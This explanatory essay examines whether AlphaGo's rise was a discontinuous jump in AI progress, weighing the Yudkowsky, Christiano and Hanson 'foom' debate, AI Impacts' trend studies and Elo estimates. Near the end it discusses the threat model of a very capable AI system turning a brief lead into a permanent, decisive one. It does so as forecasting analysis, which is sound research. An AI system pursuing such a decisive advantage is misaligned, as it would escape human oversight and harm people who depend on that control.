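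| Version of AlphaGo | Compared with | Gain | Years of progress at 200 points a year | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed, October 2015 | Best programs of 2012 | 4–5 ranks | About 5 | About 1 |
| Distributed, October 2015 | Crazy Stone in DeepMind's tests | 1,211 points | About 6 | About 6 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Best program of 2012 | About 3,200 points | 16 | About 11 |

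The figures in the last column are not adjusted for hardware or inflated ratings. The first two rows differ because Go programs improved little between 2012 and 2015. AlphaGo was much stronger than the programs people could use in 2015, but about as strong as those programs would have been if the older trend had continued.

Yudkowsky objected that someone looking back can always find a measure that makes progress look smooth. Christiano replied that his chart dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. That answers the objection about the measure, but the choice of starting year still changes the result by about five years.

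#### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends across 21 case studies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) counts a jump as substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and as large if it equals at least a hundred. The group found ten events that clearly caused large jumps. Nuclear weapons, for instance, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive.

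Go is not among the finished case studies. The closest cases are the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012. Neither had a substantial jump, though the group had only two years of results before AlexNet to extrapolate from. By Christiano's method, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui would also fall short of the ten-year threshold, while AlphaGo Zero would be close to it.

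A Go program can be almost unbeatable and still fall short of the threshold for a substantial jump. The threshold is ten years of progress, which is 2,000 Elo points at 200 points a year, and a program with half that lead already wins about 99.7% of its games.

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts takes the general view that no argument it has seen justifies thinking a large jump is more likely in AI than in other technologies, where such jumps are very rare. It considers the question open.

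### Can one insight put a project far ahead?

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that Go supported his view over Hanson's. As he recalled the debate, Hanson expected AI to need much accumulated knowledge and many specialised components, which different companies would develop and sell to each other. No laboratory could then get far ahead, because its rivals could buy the same components.

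AlphaGo Zero seemed to contradict this, because it was both simpler and stronger than every earlier version. In about two years, Go programs went from never having beaten a professional in an even game to being far better than any person. Yudkowsky had expected the fastest gains to come from AI systems that improve themselves, but here better and simpler methods were enough. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress, which his own theory had not predicted.

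The two-year figure covers only the last part of Go programs' improvement. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play, which it dates to 2017. Progress was slow over most of the human range and became very fast only at the top.

AlphaGo's history is also evidence against the idea that simplicity created the lead. DeepMind was already far ahead with the complicated program of October 2015, and simplified it later. Yudkowsky suggested that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was either Google's special chips or DeepMind's expertise. Facebook built its own version within about six months using 2,000 ordinary GPUs, so the simpler method still required a lot of hardware.

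#### Most of the pieces were not new

Maddison and colleagues and Facebook had both published hybrids of deep learning and a search algorithm before AlphaGo. Facebook's DarkForest was far weaker than AlphaGo, so the combination alone cannot explain AlphaGo's lead. Some early commentators mistook the combination for something new, including one expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016), who called AlphaGo the first clear hybrid of the two.

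Sarah Dean's retrospective *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (November 2026) calls AlphaGo's components fairly standard, which is true of most of them but not of the value network.

Yudkowsky argues that the scarcity of new ideas in AlphaGo supports his side. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he says that AlphaGo added very little to earlier AI technology and yet broke the trend in playing strength. A system with 95% of the necessary technology may therefore have much less than 95% of the performance.

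DarkForest had most of AlphaGo's main parts but was more than a thousand Elo points weaker than the version that beat Fan Hui. AlphaGo would have been about 500 points ahead even without its value network, so the gap did not come from one missing insight. Many ordinary improvements can also add up to a large gap.

#### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepts that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a big advance in one product. In *How Different AGI Software*, he argues that a single innovation can transform a company's product, but a nation's economy grows much more steadily because it depends on thousands of teams that share ideas. A Go program is like a product, while AGI would need a range of abilities closer to a nation's. On this view, even a large jump in Go is normal for narrow software and is weak evidence about AGI.

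In his 2017 reply to Yudkowsky, Hanson put AlphaGo Zero in the same family as sorting algorithms and linear regression. These are simple, general tools that perform specific tasks far better than people. He expects researchers to find more of them, but doubts that any one will be the last tool AGI needs. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and its performance depends more on its many details than on its basic design.

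Yudkowsky had already conceded that AlphaGo obviously lacks whatever makes people so general. But he argued that if AI progress depended on a large market of components, narrow AI should not have advanced this quickly with so few components.

Hanson also thinks that most progress comes from many small improvements. A reader's comment on his article gives an example from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The winning program gained about 400 Elo points in the year before it beat the top human players. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and the rest added less. AlphaGo's gains were less evenly spread. Its value network alone added between 190 and 470 points, depending on the opponent, although tuning and bug fixes also mattered a great deal in both AlphaGo and DarkForest.

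Hanson's position is weak when applied to Go because almost any result would fit it. If narrow software can advance in big jumps, his position allows for both a small lead and a huge one. He says he could be persuaded by a dataset of software projects in which some kinds of AI combine unusually large jumps with unusually broad use. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also mentions examples of big innovations that greatly improved a system. The value network might be one, but a single case is far from the dataset he asks for.

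### Would more competition have kept the lead small?

Christiano attributes AlphaGo's lead to how little anyone had previously invested in Go programs. For example, one person had written most of the Go program Zen. When a large laboratory enters a field like that, it can quickly make improvements that nobody has had the time or money to try. In an industry where many companies already spend heavily, the easy improvements are gone, and a newcomer cannot jump so far ahead. He expects companies to invest enormous sums in AI well before AGI, so he thinks a lead like AlphaGo's would be much harder to get.

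DarkForest supports the first part of this argument. Tian, a newcomer working mostly alone, came within a rank of Zen and Crazy Stone in less than a year. That would be very unlikely in a field where large teams had competed for decades.

The case also gives reason for caution about the second part of Christiano's prediction. Facebook had money, capable researchers and thousands of GPUs, and it was working on Go at the same time as DeepMind. This competition did not keep DeepMind's lead small, because Facebook put so little effort into the project. Christiano's prediction therefore depends on how much rivals invest in the particular problem that turns out to matter, and the number of large companies in the field is a poor guide to that.

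Others have taken this objection further, arguing that a crowded field can contain a neglected subfield and that the decisive advance may come from there. In 2015 many groups worked on deep learning, but few worked on deep networks that evaluate Go positions. Whether AlphaGo came out of a competitive field depends on whether "the field" means deep learning or this narrower area, and it is hard to know in advance which kind of field will matter for AGI.

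#### Was there a jump inside DeepMind?

Issawiki asks whether AlphaGo's strength also jumped inside the company, or only seemed to from outside. DeepMind has not published a full history of its internal versions, but the ratings that it has published allow a rough estimate:

| Period | Gain in Elo points | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 to October 2015 | About 1,600 | About 160 |
| October 2015 to March 2016 | 595 | About 120 |
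| March 2016 to January 2017 | About 1,120 | About 110 |

The first row assumes that Maddison and colleagues' program was about as strong as Pachi, and compares it with single-machine AlphaGo. Hardware changed between versions, and self-play ratings tend to be too high, so only the general pattern is reliable. Progress was seven to ten times as fast as Christiano's 200 points a year, but fairly even from one period to the next. Strength could still have jumped within each period, for instance when the value network first worked.

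This suggests that much of the apparent jump came from secrecy. Other programmers saw nothing between the December 2014 paper and the January 2016 announcement, then saw more than a year of fast work at once.

#### A prediction made in advance

Christiano's main complaint was that Yudkowsky claimed support from events like AlphaGo without having predicted them. The two then looked for a future event about which their predictions differed, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave it less than 4%.

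OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores within days of each other in July 2025. Yudkowsky had considered such a score at least four times as likely as Christiano had, so the result is moderate evidence for Yudkowsky's view of how suddenly AI can improve. Because two companies reported it so close together, it is not evidence that one project pulls far ahead.

According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own AI refutation that month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. These two well-funded rivals were close together, as Christiano's argument would predict, whereas in 2015 only one of the two companies behind the Go programs had invested heavily.

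### Leads in ideas, in strength and in time

Forecasters disagree partly because they treat three kinds of lead as one. In January 2016, DeepMind's lead in ideas was narrow, since the main idea its rivals lacked was a working value network, and Facebook's researchers had already proposed one. AlphaGo's lead in strength was very large, at about 1,200 Elo points over DarkForest. Its lead in time was about a year, since DeepZenGo first beat a professional in an even game 13 months after AlphaGo did.

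Rivals closed most of AlphaGo's 1,200-point lead in little more than a year, because they also began to improve much faster. At the old rate of 200 points a year, closing the whole lead would have taken six years. The "years ahead of trend" that Christiano and AI Impacts calculate therefore measure how unusual an advance was, and can greatly overstate how long others will take to match it.

Even the figure of one year is hard to generalise, because DeepMind published its work on AlphaGo. If it had published nothing, other teams would have had to work out for themselves how to train a value network, and forecasters can't tell from Go how long that would have taken. A company that expected its lead to bring it great wealth or power would have a strong reason not to publish.

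Whether a brief lead is enough depends on what the leader can do with it. It is enough to win a one-off contest, such as the match against Fan Hui. DeepMind kept its lead for longer by continuing to improve AlphaGo while others copied older versions. Yudkowsky worries that a very capable AI system could turn a brief lead into a permanent one. A Go program can't do that, so AlphaGo is not evidence for or against this part of his argument.

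### How much one case can support

Go is unusually well suited to AI because the rules are fixed, every game has a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself at no risk. Yudkowsky acknowledges this but replies that people had the same rules and still took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. His reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks Go is easy, but it does not settle whether progress would be as fast in medicine or business, where experiments are slow and nobody has a perfect simulator.

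The game also offered little commercial reward. Issawiki raises the question of whether there would have been any jump if strong Go programs had been worth much money, since companies might then have built better ones sooner. It compares this with an experiment outlined by AI Impacts, in which researchers would work on modern problems with today's computers but only the neural network methods of the 1970s or 1980s. A similar test in Go would help separate the effect of new ideas from that of new hardware.

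One researcher and an intern built DarkForest with some engineering help, so AlphaGo's lead over it in 2016 doesn't show how large the gap would be between two laboratories that were both trying as hard as they could.

People also remember AlphaGo because it was surprising, and cases chosen for that reason make jumps look more common than they are. AI Impacts found clear, large jumps in 12 of the 38 trends it studied, but it treats that figure as an upper limit because it picked most of the trends for looking likely to contain a jump. Chess gets less attention in this debate, although its ratings cover a much longer period without a substantial jump.

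More examples may not end the disagreement, because forecasters can draw opposite conclusions from the same example. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's article, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020, in which a simple design and a lot of computing power beat more specialised systems. Christiano thought GPT-3 was roughly in line with existing trends.

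A single match can mislead a careful observer. In AlphaGo's early games against Lee Sedol, human experts thought the play was even until the program came out ahead. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) drew conclusions about superhuman play from this pattern. Yudkowsky published the article during the third game. After AlphaGo lost the fourth, he added a note that the loss had at least partly invalidated what he had written.
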